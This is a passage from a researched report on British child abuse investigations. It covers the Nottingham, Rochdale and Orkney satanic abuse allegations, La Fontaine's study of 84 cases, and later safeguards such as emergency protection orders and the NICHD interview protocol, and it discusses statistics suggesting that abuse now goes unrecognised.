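| Theme | Home of a boy aged four | Home of two sisters | Home of a brother and sister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing sheep | 21 January | 25 February (foster mother asked about animals) | 9 February (foster mother asked about sheep) |
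| Killing babies | 21 January | 10 February | 21 February |
| A bath full of blood | 27 February | 26 February | 17 March |

Another passage in the team's report gives slightly different dates for some of these remarks, so their exact order in February is uncertain. But the table supports the team's view that the children or their foster parents were influencing one another. In two of the homes, the foster mother raised the subject of animals herself.

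The briefing gives a better account of how the stories grew than of how they began. The four-year-old had mentioned sheep and dead babies almost three weeks earlier. The team pointed out that he had seen an older girl dressed as a witch in a school pantomime on 9 December, but his diary records that on 21 November he had already described his father dressed as a witch. He had also had play therapy in 1987, and his social workers' manager refused to give the team the recordings. The team suggested children's television as another possible source, since two recent serials featured tunnels, witches and a big house, but it never learned whether the children had watched them. Another possibility is that his father really did dress up to frighten him.

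The social workers insisted that they believed the children, but nobody could have believed everything in the diaries. In one entry, the family kills a sheep with their fingernails and then takes it to hospital to get better. In another, a child says that someone murdered her when she was a baby. Adults had to decide which statements to take literally, and they used their theory to help them choose. When a girl said her father had cut her stomach open in the living room, a surgeon recognised the scar as one from his own operation. Someone then suggested that the satanists had cut along the same line to hide what they had done.

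The most disturbing interviews were with a 17-year-old relative. After three months of what her social workers called therapy, she had described at least seven child murders and acts of cannibalism. In the transcript, a social worker asks if a woman gave her a knife. The teenager says no, and the social worker replies, "I think she did." Another question is how many babies she killed, "more than one, 3?, 30?"

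On the advice of John Newson, a professor of child development, the police then let her talk freely on video before asking probing questions in a second interview. She told them that none of it was true. She had learned the story from the social workers, who had told her what the four-year-old said, and she was afraid he would get into trouble if she did not support him. Newson thought that she now half believed the story, which would mean that the people responsible for helping a disturbed teenager had led her to suspect that she was a murderer.

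The team learned of eleven more children during its five months of work. One eight-year-old boy in care said that a woman had put a baby in a microwave oven. He said this within a week of a conference in Reading where Nottingham social workers had heard an American speaker describe children saying the same thing.

### What remained true in Nottingham

The team found no evidence of satanic abuse, but it never doubted that the family had sexually abused the children. Plenty of medical evidence also indicated that someone had burned them. The team thought the adults might have amused themselves by terrifying the children, perhaps with Halloween masks and realistic dolls. A small child who had been through that might well call the adults witches and monsters.

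Real abuse and false elaboration can therefore occur in the same case, so each claim needs its own evidence. Social workers wrongly treated the convictions as evidence that someone had murdered babies in a council house with thin walls and watchful neighbours. Police officers who lost patience with the diaries risked the opposite mistake of doubting the convictions because there had been no murders.

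One part of the diaries may have deserved much more attention. In March 1988 a girl said that a stranger had driven the children to a large house and that people there had abused and filmed them. Other children gave similar accounts, which at first contained no witches or sacrifices. A man in prison for his part in the abuse later told the team that his wife used to go off with the children and a friend, whose name matched one the children had used. The team suspected that the family might have sold the children to other abusers.

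The evidence was far from clear. The girl spoke after the briefing on satanic indicators, and some details of the house resembled one of the television serials. But nobody had asked the judge for permission to interview the children properly while their memories were fresh. The team wrote that "the baby was thrown out with the Satanic bath water". Its formal conclusion that there was no evidence of other organised abuse is weaker than its conclusion about satanism, because investigators searched much less thoroughly for the men than for the tunnels.

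In Humberside, according to a police officer there, a campaigner against satanic abuse spent many hours with two 11-year-old boys, who eventually accused a schoolmaster. The accusations proved false and discredited the boys as witnesses, so prosecutors had to drop serious charges against two other men in a case that police considered strong.

The team urged Nottinghamshire to stop using the indicators and giving talks based on them, because it considered the material "contagious". The team's own account barely circulated. The Spectator (1990) quoted the phrase "no empirical evidence" from the only part that had been published. According to Anning and colleagues, managers forbade the team to discuss its findings, while the social workers on the case continued to lecture around the country. The social workers had already told 230 professionals at the Reading conference that they were convinced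 the children were telling the truth. When the team asked the NSPCC, the national children's charity, about satanic abuse, the charity referred it back to Nottingham social services, which had supplied the charity's material.

The journalists published the shorter report online in 1997, and the council obtained an injunction to remove it, as The Independent reported. The report came too late to help the families in Rochdale or Orkney.

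### Rochdale and a boy who dreamed of ghosts

The Rochdale case began in 1990 on the Langley estate in Middleton, near Manchester, when a seven-year-old boy told his teachers that he had been dreaming of ghosts. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Rochdale child abuse case & inquiry*, social workers who knew about satanic indicators thought they had found a group of devil worshippers. Dreams about ghosts are common at that age, so his were very weak evidence of devil worship, though they might have justified asking him what was frightening him.

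Accounts differ on how many children the council removed. IICSA's *The Middleton case* gives the number as 20, from six families, while the University of Edinburgh gives it as 19, from three families. A summary of the court judgment, *Rochdale Metropolitan Borough Council v A 1991*, mentions ten, perhaps because the judgment did not cover all of the families. The council stopped the families from seeing the children and asked the High Court to make the removals permanent. The police dropped their investigation, according to Hopkins (2006), who reviewed a BBC documentary about the case.

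On 7 March 1991 Mr Justice Douglas Brown ruled that the council had not proved the allegations, and he sent home all but four of the ten children. He found that the interviews were very poor and did not meet the requirements of the Cleveland report. Interviewers had not recorded them on video, so nobody could check exactly what they had asked. The council had also not consulted a psychiatrist or psychologist before removing the children.

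The failure to learn from Cleveland was partly bureaucratic. Government inspectors found that Rochdale was still using child abuse guidelines that predated *Working Together*, the national guidance issued with the Cleveland report in 1988. The judge called the staff "decent people" who had acted in what they thought were the children's best interests, and credited them with acknowledging most of their mistakes.

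Some of the children spent three months in care and others as long as ten years. In 2006 a group of them, by then adults, sued the council for compensation and an apology. The court's decision to keep four of the ten away from home is not evidence of ritual abuse, because a child may need to be in care for many other reasons.

### The allegations against four Orkney families

The Orkney case, like the Nottingham one, began with children who really had been abused. The W family, as the later inquiry called them, had 15 children and lived on the small island of South Ronaldsay. The father went to prison in 1987 for abusing them. In November 1990, after an allegation of sexual abuse by older brothers, social workers took the seven youngest to the Scottish mainland. Doctors there found signs that they interpreted as evidence that the children had been sexually abused since the father's imprisonment.

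Social workers from the Royal Scottish Society for Prevention of Cruelty to Children (RSSPCC), a charity, then interviewed the children with a police officer present. According to *Are we learning anything?*, a post on the lawyer's blog Suesspicious Minds, one child described adults and children dancing in a circle at a quarry in an interview on 6 February 1991. The child said a cloaked minister pulled children into the middle with a hook and abused them. The child also named the parents of four other families.

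Two siblings gave similar accounts on 12 and 13 February. The agencies treated these as corroboration, but the children had had six days to hear about the first account, and the interviewers could have carried details from one child to the next. When the interviewers asked one girl about the turtle costumes her sibling had mentioned, she then described the same kind of abuse. The agencies gave little weight to the answer of a boy interviewed on 13 February, who said he knew nothing about any of it and had probably been at the beach.

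By 14 February social workers and police had decided to remove nine children from the four families. One manager said there was enough evidence "to sink the Titanic". The council had never dealt with these families and did not know how many children they had. Its officials spent the next two weeks arranging flights and foster homes. That was a long time to leave the children there if officials thought they were in immediate danger, and if the children could safely wait, there was time to find out more about them first.

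On 20 February the child who had made the first allegation asked the interviewers, "Did you know this was all a lie?" Three days later another sibling firmly denied that any of it had happened. The first account was almost the entire case against the four families, so the retraction should at least have stopped the operation while someone looked into it, even though retractions can be false. The social workers who came from the mainland to help did not know about the retraction.

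The council obtained place of safety orders for all nine children at a hearing that lasted no more than 25 minutes. That night, at a meeting of about 50 professionals, the mainland social workers objected to the plan. They were still arguing at eleven o'clock, and agreed to take part only because they thought the removals would go ahead anyway and be worse for the children without them.

### The removal of 27 February and the sheriff's ruling

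At about seven the next morning, police and social workers took five boys and four girls, aged between 8 and 15, from their homes. The children could not bring any belongings. The authorities flew them to the mainland, separated brothers and sisters, allowed no contact with their parents, and held back letters from home. Police took "three masks, two hoods, one black cloak" from the minister's house. When police returned these items, the minister refused to sign the receipt until it described them as nativity masks, academic hoods and a priest's robe.

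Medical examinations found no evidence of abuse. A normal examination cannot rule out abuse, but there was no contrary evidence from the nine children. None of them had made a complaint before the removal, and they denied that anyone had abused them. Interviewers saw one boy ten times in five weeks.

Some of the children talked about dances with lanterns, where a man in a circle pulled people in with a shepherd's crook. This may have been an innocent dance that the W children had turned into a story of abuse. The children who described it may also have picked up the details from their interviewers. Sarah Nelson, a researcher on child sexual abuse, gives these statements more weight. In *The Legacy of Orkney for Child Protection*, she says that several of the nine children appeared to confirm parts of the W children's accounts through words, drawings and behaviour. She adds that no court has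 ever tested the evidence.

In Scotland, a panel of lay people decides what should happen to a child, but a sheriff, who is a judge, must settle any dispute about the facts. The panel twice extended the Orkney children's detention by 21 days. At the second hearing, the official presenting the case refused to let the parents' lawyers use the medical reports. On 4 April, Sheriff David Kelbie dismissed the case at a procedural stage without hearing the full evidence, The Independent reported, and said that the sooner the children were back with their parents the better. The children flew home that day.

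In June Scotland's highest civil court ruled that Kelbie had been wrong to dismiss the case. The official in charge then dropped the case, partly because of the publicity, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Orkney child abuse case & inquiry*. Kelbie's intervention ended a detention that had little justification, but it also denied the parents a proper hearing at which they could have cleared their names.

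Even so, the untested evidence was weak. It consisted mainly of statements by three children from another family, one of whom had said it was a lie. Nelson's point shows that the allegations remain formally undecided, but it does not make them more likely to be true.

### What the Clyde inquiry found

The government asked Lord Clyde, a Scottish judge, to find out how the removal had come about, but not to decide whether the allegations were true. He published his report in October 1992, with 135 criticisms and comments and 194 recommendations. Opposition MPs put the cost at about £6 million, while the minister, Ian Lang, said the Scottish Office had so far paid £2.25 million (Hansard (1992)).

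Clyde found that everyone had acted in good faith but almost nobody had stopped to think. No one formally assessed the risk to each child or considered alternatives to removal. According to the Therapeutic Care Journal's *The Orkney Inquiry*, officials assumed the evidence was sound because they trusted the RSSPCC's expertise. Junior staff were shocked by the plan but did not challenge it. When the medical examinations showed nothing, the agencies did not reassess the case.

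Clyde criticised the interviews for many of the faults that Butler-Sloss had warned about (*Appendix I* reproduces his criticisms). Interviewers pursued their own agenda and sometimes ignored what a child wanted to talk about. They overstressed their belief in the allegations, asked leading questions and brought back earlier drawings to prompt the children. They had no adequate plan for a child who denied everything. Clyde thought the children might have concluded that there was little point in disagreeing. He also found that the interviewers had treated the children with proper care and concern, but this had not made the interviews reliable.

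Clyde's most important advice was that taking a child's allegation seriously is different from believing it. Many social workers at the time had learned to always believe children, which may help explain why the Cleveland report had so little effect. A professional who had read it mainly as a warning against relying on disputed physical signs could have felt more confident in Orkney, where children had described abuse. Clyde found that social workers there had failed to consider the Cleveland report at all. The council's only child protection policy was a 1984 memorandum on physical injuries.

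Clyde said that the authorities should remove a child only after considering every other way of protecting them. He wanted investigators to hold no more than two interviews if possible. He considered the timing of the removals "beyond serious criticism", although newspapers had made "dawn raids" the symbol of the case. He also pointed out that the public had blamed social workers for a joint operation with the police.

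One father told Cusick (1992), in *Catalogue of mistakes in Orkney child abuse affair*, that the parents had been "fully vindicated". Clyde had made no finding about them, though he said he would be sorry if the presumption of innocence did not settle the matter. In 1996 the council apologised to the four families and paid £10,000 to each child and £5,000 to each parent.

The W children received no apology or compensation. One of them later wrote in a memoir that a care worker had abused her after the authorities took her away from her father. She had told nobody, and the authorities assumed that her brothers were responsible. If her account is correct, investigators had missed an abuser in the care system while extending their inquiry to four other families.

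### La Fontaine's 84 cases

After Orkney, the Department of Health asked the anthropologist Jean La Fontaine to study ritual abuse allegations across England and Wales. She used a survey of police forces, social services departments and NSPCC teams about cases between 1988 and 1991. She then read police and council files and the papers of children who were wards of court, and interviewed some of the professionals involved. Her 1994 report covered 84 cases.

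She treated sexual abuse and ritual as separate questions. In 35 of the 84 cases, the claim of sexual abuse had support besides the allegation. The Therapeutic Care Journal's *Speak of the Devil*, a summary of her later book on the research, reports that 60% of the 35 had medical evidence, 57% had a guilty plea and 33% had a witness statement. Many cases had more than one kind of support.

The medical evidence dates from a time when doctors often misread physical signs, so the count of 35 corroborated cases may be too high. Even if all of that evidence were worthless, about 20 cases with guilty pleas would remain. The other 49 cases were uncorroborated, but those children may still have been abused.

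Only three cases had evidence of ritual. La Fontaine (1997) wrote in *The Controversy over Satanic Ritual Abuse* that the rituals were all different and that the man at the centre of each case had invented them. Few people took part, and there was no human sacrifice or cannibalism. Police had material evidence to support the victims' accounts in these cases, but not in the others. The men had claimed magical powers to impress the children and keep them quiet.

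La Fontaine classed none of the three cases with evidence of ritual as satanic, because the rituals were a means to the abuse. *Satanic abuse dismissed as 'myth' by government inquiry* (Waterhouse, 1994) reports that she counted abuse as satanic only if it formed part of a rite with a magical or religious purpose. A looser definition would have raised her total from none to three at most, because the other 81 cases had no evidence of any ritual. Investigators may still find it hard to tell what an abuser believes, and the distinction hardly matters to a frightened child.

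La Fontaine also found that the allegations had spread from one team of social workers in Nottingham, and that the East Midlands, London and Manchester had a disproportionate number. Most cases involved poor families, often large ones, whereas American accusations had usually come from middle-class parents. More than 60% of the cases included some feature that appeared in no other case, which undermines the claim that the children were all telling the same story. La Fontaine said that small children had often not described satanic abuse at all. "They said bits and pieces that were picked up by the adults," she said in *Report dismisses Satanic child abuse as a myth*.

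### Objections to her method

In *Satanic disabuser*, Kitzinger (1995) put several criticisms to La Fontaine, including a complaint from psychologists and therapists that La Fontaine had not interviewed any adults who said they had survived satanic abuse. La Fontaine replied that she could not have found a representative sample, only self-selected volunteers. That is a good reason not to use such interviews to estimate how common the abuse was, but a weaker reason to leave them out of a search for evidence that it existed, since one adult who could lead police to a body or a film would have mattered more than a representative sample.

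The psychologist Ashley Conway argued that severe trauma can cause amnesia, so changing stories were "completely consistent" with genuine abuse. But stories also change under repeated suggestive questioning.

Others said that satanists were too well organised to leave evidence. No investigation could disprove this claim, and it fits the British cases badly. In Nottingham, the supposed conspirators included adults with learning disabilities whom the police, social services and neighbours were already watching.

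The psychotherapist Valerie Sinason found it disturbing that people took one anthropologist's reading of transcripts more seriously than the views of 40 senior clinicians. La Fontaine, the anthropologist, answered that only one Galileo had said the earth moved round the sun, and that "numbers of believers don't count". The comparison was immodest, but clinicians do not check whether patients' stories are true just by hearing similar ones. Sinason had a stronger objection to the reliance on transcripts, because La Fontaine depended largely on other people's records, which were often poor, and could not recover evidence that investigators had failed to collect.

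The health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, announced that La Fontaine's study had "exposed the myth of satanic abuse". La Fontaine had told officials beforehand that this wording was unfortunate and overdramatic, because she could speak only about the 84 cases. She was more worried that adults were looking for buried bodies and trying to extract evidence from very damaged children while neglecting the children's needs.

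## New safeguards, and the charge that abuse is now missed

By the time Lord Clyde reported on Orkney in October 1992, England and Wales had abolished the place of safety order. New laws and guidance in the 1990s also changed how British authorities investigate suspected abuse and interview children. These reforms addressed most of the failures in Cleveland, Rochdale and Orkney, but critics now accuse professionals of failing to notice sexual abuse unless a child tells them about it.

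### Emergency powers since 1991

The *Children Act 1989*, in force since October 1991, replaced the place of safety order with the emergency protection order. The new order requires reasonable cause to believe that a child is likely to suffer significant harm unless the authorities remove the child or keep the child somewhere safe, such as a hospital. Reasonable cause to believe that someone is ill-treating the child is no longer enough, so social workers have to explain why the child cannot go home as well as why they suspect abuse. A council can also obtain an order if someone is frustrating its enquiries by unreasonably refusing urgent access to the child.

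| | Place of safety order | Emergency protection order |
|---|---|---|
| Longest period | 28 days | 8 days, with one extension of up to 7 |
| Parents' right to challenge | None against a justice's order | Application to end the order, at first only after 72 hours |
| Contact with parents | Not covered by the order | Reasonable contact, unless the court restricts it |
| Police detention without a court order | 8 days | 72 hours |

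Citizens Advice's *Child abuse* says that the council must review the case every day and return the child as soon as that appears safe. According to the Family Rights Group, a charity that advises families, children's services must also allow reasonable contact between child and parents. The court can now also control medical examinations, and a child old enough to understand can refuse one.

Parents' right to challenge the order was weak at first. They could not appeal, and those who had notice of the original hearing and attended it could not apply to end the order. Other parents had to wait 72 hours before a court could hear their application, until Parliament legislated in 2008 to remove the delay.

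The *Children Act 1989* created the child assessment order for cases that were worrying but not urgent. It lasts up to seven days and requires whoever has the child to produce them for an assessment. A court cannot make one if it thinks an emergency protection order is necessary. An assessment order could have suited a Cleveland child with a doubtful physical sign and no other cause for concern, though councils have rarely used these orders.

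The new test might not have stopped many of the Cleveland removals. "Reasonable cause to believe" is still a low standard, and a magistrate who heard a consultant's firm diagnosis might easily have concluded that the child would suffer more abuse at home. But the council would have had to justify each removal again within days. Judges have since interpreted the test strictly. In 2006 McFarlane, then a High Court judge, ruled that vague allegations of sexual abuse would rarely justify an emergency order without evidence of immediate risk.

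Scotland reformed its law with the Children (Scotland) Act 1995, which took effect in 1997. A sheriff can make a child protection order if there are reasonable grounds to believe that a child is suffering significant harm, or soon will, and that the order is necessary. A children's hearing normally considers the case on the second working day after the removal. The parents or the child can ask a sheriff to cancel the order, and the sheriff must decide within three working days, whereas the Orkney families waited five weeks for a sheriff to consider their case. If nobody challenges the order, it lasts until a further hearing on the eighth working day.

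The 1995 Act also let a sheriff exclude a suspected abuser from the home so that the child could stay. England added a similar power a year later. Excluding an innocent father is still a serious wrong, but the child remains at home with the other parent and stays at the same school.

### Joint investigation and the video camera

In Cleveland the police and social workers had stopped working together because they disagreed about the medical signs. Under national guidance issued with the inquiry report in 1988, police and social workers were to investigate jointly. A council in England must now make enquiries under section 47 of the Children Act if it has reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering significant harm. Social workers, police and health staff first hold a strategy discussion to share what they know. A doctor's opinion is one part of the evidence, and a police surgeon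 who disagrees can say so in that discussion.

One risk of joint work is that social workers leave the decision to the police. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a family court can protect a child if abuse is more likely than not. *The scale and nature of child sexual abuse* (Karsna and Cain, 2026), a review for the Centre of expertise on child sexual abuse, reports that 58% of the police investigations that ended in 2024/25 closed because of evidential difficulties and only 14% led to a charge or summons. If social workers assumed that no abuse had happened whenever there was no charge, they would fail to protect many children.

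Unfilmed interviews had been a problem in cases such as Rochdale. From October 1992, criminal courts in England and Wales could accept a video of a child's interview in place of the child's main evidence, although the child still had to face cross-examination. The government's *Memorandum of Good Practice*, published that year, told interviewers to begin with the child's own account and leave closed questions until late in the interview. *Achieving Best Evidence* replaced it in 2002.

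Recording an interview spares the child from repeating the account to several professionals and lets the defence check whether the interviewer suggested it. The recording cannot show what a parent had already asked at home, which was a large part of the problem in Christchurch.

The written advice changed interviewers' habits less than its drafters had hoped. In 2001 Kathleen Sternberg, Michael Lamb and colleagues published an analysis of 119 recorded interviews by British police. The interviewers seldom asked open questions, and almost 40% of the information they obtained came from suggestive questions or questions that offered the child a choice of answers. They knew the principles but had no script for applying them.

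### A script for open questions

Lamb, Sternberg and other researchers had been developing such a script at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) during the 1990s. The NICHD protocol gives the interviewer the words to use at each stage.

1. **Ground rules.** The interviewer asks the child to tell the truth, to say "I don't know" when that is the answer, and to correct the interviewer's mistakes. The child practises these rules on simple examples.
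2. **Rapport.** The child talks about things he or she likes doing.
3. **Practice in remembering.** The child describes a recent harmless event, such as a birthday, from beginning to end. This teaches the child that the interviewer wants a full account and does not already know the answers.
4. **Raising the subject.** The interviewer asks why the child has come to talk. If the child does not say, the prompts become gradually more specific, but the interviewer avoids naming a suspect or an act that the child has not mentioned.
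5. **The child's account.** The interviewer asks the child to tell everything that happened, then asks for more about things the child has already said. If it happened more than once, the child describes separate occasions.
6. **Specific questions.** Questions about who, where and when come next. The interviewer asks yes-or-no questions only at the end, if essential details are still missing, and follows them with another open question.
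7. **Closing.** The conversation ends on a neutral subject.

Under the protocol, unlike in the McMartin interviews, interviewers should not show disapproval when a child says nothing happened, and most of the details should come from the child.

In 2007 Lamb and colleagues reviewed field studies from several countries. Interviewers who used the protocol asked at least three times as many open questions as before, and about half as many suggestive or multiple-choice ones. The change improves children's accounts because details that children recall freely are generally more accurate than details they accept from a question. But in most of these cases nobody knew for certain what had happened to the children, so researchers could assess the types of question asked much better than the accuracy of the answers.

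Two other kinds of study help fill that gap. In an experiment published in 2013 by Deirdre Brown and colleagues, children aged five to seven described a staged event some weeks later, and their answers to open questions were highly accurate. In Israel, Irit Hershkowitz and colleagues had asked 42 experienced investigators to judge allegations that independent evidence made either plausible or implausible. The investigators judged correctly more often when the interviewer had followed the protocol. This result is probably the most relevant, because it suggests that a better interview can help expose false allegations as well as support true ones.

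The protocol's developers carried out much of this research themselves. They also found that interviewers went back to their old habits within months when regular feedback on their work stopped, and that many children who had probably been abused still did not report it. A revised version therefore has the interviewer offer more encouragement and warmth, without rewarding any particular answer. In an Israeli study in 2014, suspected victims of abuse in the family were more likely to make an allegation with the revised version than with the original.

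### The gap between estimates and recorded cases

Glinski, of the Centre of expertise, argues that Cleveland left a much worse legacy than these reforms suggest. She writes that professionals are "scared to ask questions" in case they lead a child's answers, and that judges and others still repeat the warning "beware the lessons of Cleveland". When she spoke to a conference of 100 social workers, none said they had learned about child sexual abuse in their initial training or since.

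Karsna and Cain estimate that at least 500,000 children in England and Wales suffer sexual abuse involving physical contact every year. Social workers in England recorded concerns about sexual abuse or exploitation in 43,890 assessments in 2024/25. Only 2,190 children were placed on a child protection plan for sexual abuse, the second-lowest number in 32 years. A plan sets out how the authorities will protect a child at risk of significant harm.

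The three figures count different things. Karsna and Cain took the percentages of children who reported recent abuse in Northern European surveys and applied them to the population of England and Wales. Their total includes abuse by strangers and other children. A child may not need a plan if the parents have already dealt with the danger. The 43,890 assessments cover only England and can include the same child twice, or a child who has harmed another.

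The Department for Education's official statistics, *Children in need*, count individual children. Social workers identified concerns about sexual abuse for 29,560 children and about exploitation for 12,120. As 2,740 children were in both groups, the total was about 38,900. If England has 95% of the estimated 500,000 victims, in line with its share of the population, that is about one in twelve of them. The gap would remain unless the estimate were several times too high.

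The lifetime estimates are less certain. Karsna and Cain estimated that one in six children suffer sexual abuse, while Glinski used a figure of one in ten in 2024. In the 2024 Crime Survey for England and Wales, 21.7% of women aged 18 to 24 reported abuse in childhood, which fits the new estimate of 20% for girls. Only 4.5% of men that age did, less than half the new estimate of 10% for boys, which relies on the international research.

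The survey also suggests that officials rarely notice abuse for themselves. Among adults who had suffered sexual abuse as children, 71% of men and 53% of women had told nobody at the time. Only 6% of victims said that someone in an official position had found out without hearing it from them. But many respondents grew up before 1987, so the survey cannot show that officials became less observant after Cleveland.

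### What went wrong in the serious cases

The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel's *I wanted them all to notice* (2024) provides more direct evidence about current practice. The panel, an independent body that reviews serious failures in England, examined 136 local reviews of cases of sexual abuse in the family between 2018 and 2023. It also spoke to 107 practitioners who had been involved in some of them.

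The panel found that practitioners relied overwhelmingly on children to report abuse in words, which leaves out babies and children who cannot speak. Many practitioners believed they must not raise the subject with a child in case doing so damaged a future prosecution. One victim told the panel that they had found it too difficult to talk and had wanted adults "to ask me what was going on".

Waiting for children to speak was one failure, but adults also often ignored or disbelieved children who did. In nearly three-quarters of the reviews, a child had told someone. If the child later retracted the allegation, practitioners took this as proof that nothing had happened, the opposite of the 1980s mistake of treating a retraction as a sign of abuse. In over a third of the reviews, the authorities already knew that the abuser posed a sexual risk, so recognising it did not require a medical sign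 or a leading question. Practitioners sometimes did not tell a mother about her partner's previous convictions.

These were serious cases in which something had already gone badly wrong, so they cannot show how often professionals respond well. The panel did not think the cases were unusual, because earlier inspections had found similar problems. The panel's report is not fully independent evidence for Glinski's argument, because she and colleagues at the Centre of expertise worked on it.

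The fear of asking seems to come partly from misunderstanding the research on suggestion. The danger comes from leading questions and pressure like those used at McMartin. A teacher who asks an unhappy child what is wrong has not suggested an answer. The rules for formal interviews introduced after Cleveland may have made some professionals think that any question was dangerous, although the NICHD protocol consists almost entirely of questions and prompts.

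### Other reasons for the fall in protection plans

If Cleveland had caused the fall in child protection plans for sexual abuse, one would expect the fall to have begun soon after 1987. The Department for Education's figures start only in 1994, so they cannot show whether it did. The number of plans halved between 1994 and 2001 and has declined slowly since. This could be a delayed reaction to Cleveland, Rochdale and Orkney together, but in the mid-1990s the government was also urging councils to investigate fewer families and support more of them.

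The United States had a similar fall at the same time. David Finkelhor and Lisa Jones found that confirmed cases of child sexual abuse there dropped by about 40% between 1992 and 2000, and argued that part of the drop was a real decline in abuse. Cleveland is very unlikely to have influenced American social workers, although the McMartin case may have. English survey evidence gives less support for a real decline, because the youngest adults were the most likely to report abuse. Some of the abuse they reported was online or did not involve contact, and younger people may also be more willing to call an experience abuse.

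Some children are also missing from the sexual abuse figures because councils give each plan one main category. In 2025, 4,130 children with recorded concerns about sexual abuse started a plan, but only 38% of those plans were categorised as sexual abuse, while 35% were categorised as neglect and 20% as emotional abuse. The department suggests that cases have become more complex, so that a child with several problems is more likely to have a plan for neglect.

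But relabelling does not explain most of the recent fall. The annual number of plans for sexual abuse fell by 26%, or about 770, between 2016 and 2025. Over the same period, the share categorised as sexual abuse dropped from 40% to 38% among children with concerns about abuse, and from 25% to 16% among those with concerns about exploitation. If the 2016 shares had applied in 2025, there would have been roughly 250 more such plans, though that figure counts some children twice.

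The number of children whom social workers assessed with concerns about sexual abuse rose by 5% between 2016 and 2025, but the share who started a plan of any kind fell from 17% in 2017 to 14%. If fear had stopped social workers from recording sexual abuse, the number assessed would probably have fallen too, unless abuse was rising. Police did record 41% more contact offences, but the increase is much smaller without crimes reported more than a year after they happened.

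Councils made a record 230,590 section 47 enquiries in 2025, according to the Department for Education, so they are not investigating less overall. But for every 100 enquiries, they held only 31 child protection conferences, the meetings that decide whether a child needs a plan, down from 47 in 2013. The fall affects every kind of abuse, so it needs a more general explanation than Cleveland. Councils may be making more enquiries into weak cases, helping families in other ways, or setting a higher bar because they are short of staff and money, but the figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

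Neighbouring councils with similar populations also differ widely, which the department attributes mainly to recording and practice. A national fear of another Cleveland would not explain these differences. Karsna and Cain report that police in the North East, which includes the old county of Cleveland, record more child sexual abuse offences per head than police in London or the South East.

The panel itself points to more recent causes. It says that attention to abuse within families faded over about 20 years, as the public and professionals concentrated on institutions, famous abusers and exploitation outside the home. Skills disappeared at the same time. Cleveland may plausibly have contributed to the lack of training by making sexual abuse a subject that universities and managers preferred to avoid, but the evidence is mainly testimony from people who work in the field. Nobody has shown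 how much of the decline, if any, Cleveland caused.

### Why a lower threshold is not enough

Suppose councils hear concerns about 1,000 children, 200 of whom are being abused at home. The table uses invented figures to compare three ways of deciding which children to remove.

| Policy | Abused children removed | Abused children left at home | Other children removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act only on strong suspicion | 100 | 100 | 40 |
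| Act on weaker suspicion, with the same evidence | 160 | 40 | 160 |
| Investigate on weaker suspicion, then remove on better evidence | 130 | 70 | 16 |

Lowering the threshold from strong to weaker suspicion protects 60 more abused children but also removes 120 more children who were not abused. This is justified only if leaving a child with an abuser is more than twice as harmful as a mistaken removal. That comparison depends partly on how long mistaken removals last, since one that a court reverses after three days does less harm than one that lasts for months.

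The third policy starts with the same 320 children as the second, and trained interviewers and social workers investigate each case before anyone removes a child. In this example, they find grounds to act for 130 of the 160 abused children and 16 of the others. The council leaves fewer abused children at home and removes fewer children by mistake than if it acted only on strong suspicion. But it has to investigate more families, which costs money and causes distress, and 30 of the abused children it investigates still go unprotected.

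The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April according to the NSPCC's *Mandatory reporting of child sexual abuse* (2026), requires teachers, health staff, sports coaches and others who work with children in England to report sexual abuse. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says the duty applies if a child or an abuser tells them about the abuse, or if they witness it. Failing to report can lead to a ban on working with children, but it is not a crime, because ministers feared a "chilling effect" on volunteers. A minister quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Offences against Children* (2026) expected the duty to start at least 12 months after the Act became law.

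The duty does not cover signs of abuse, although the national inquiry into child sexual abuse had recommended that it should. Oswald, Altuntas and McLaughlan criticised the omission in *Critical Gaps in the Mandatory Reporting Provisions* while the bill was before Parliament. In the Lords, Baroness Walmsley argued that the omission would make the law fail, since disclosure and direct witnesses were "vanishingly rare" (Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Baroness Walmsley contributions to the Crime and Policing Bill 2024-26*). She overstated how rare disclosure is, since 47% of the women in the Crime Survey who had suffered abuse had told someone at the time. But few had told a professional, so a duty limited to what professionals hear or see will miss most victims.

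A survivors' organisation told Community Care that the government's reason for the omission was that people do not yet understand what indicators of abuse look like. The amendment Walmsley supported covered physical signs and sexualised behaviour, but also "other behaviour", which could include the nightmares and tantrums that misled the jury in Christchurch. Professionals should be free to ask about such behaviour, and a report need lead only to an enquiry. But a legal duty to report it would be much easier to justify if researchers first measured how often each sign appears in children who have not been abused.
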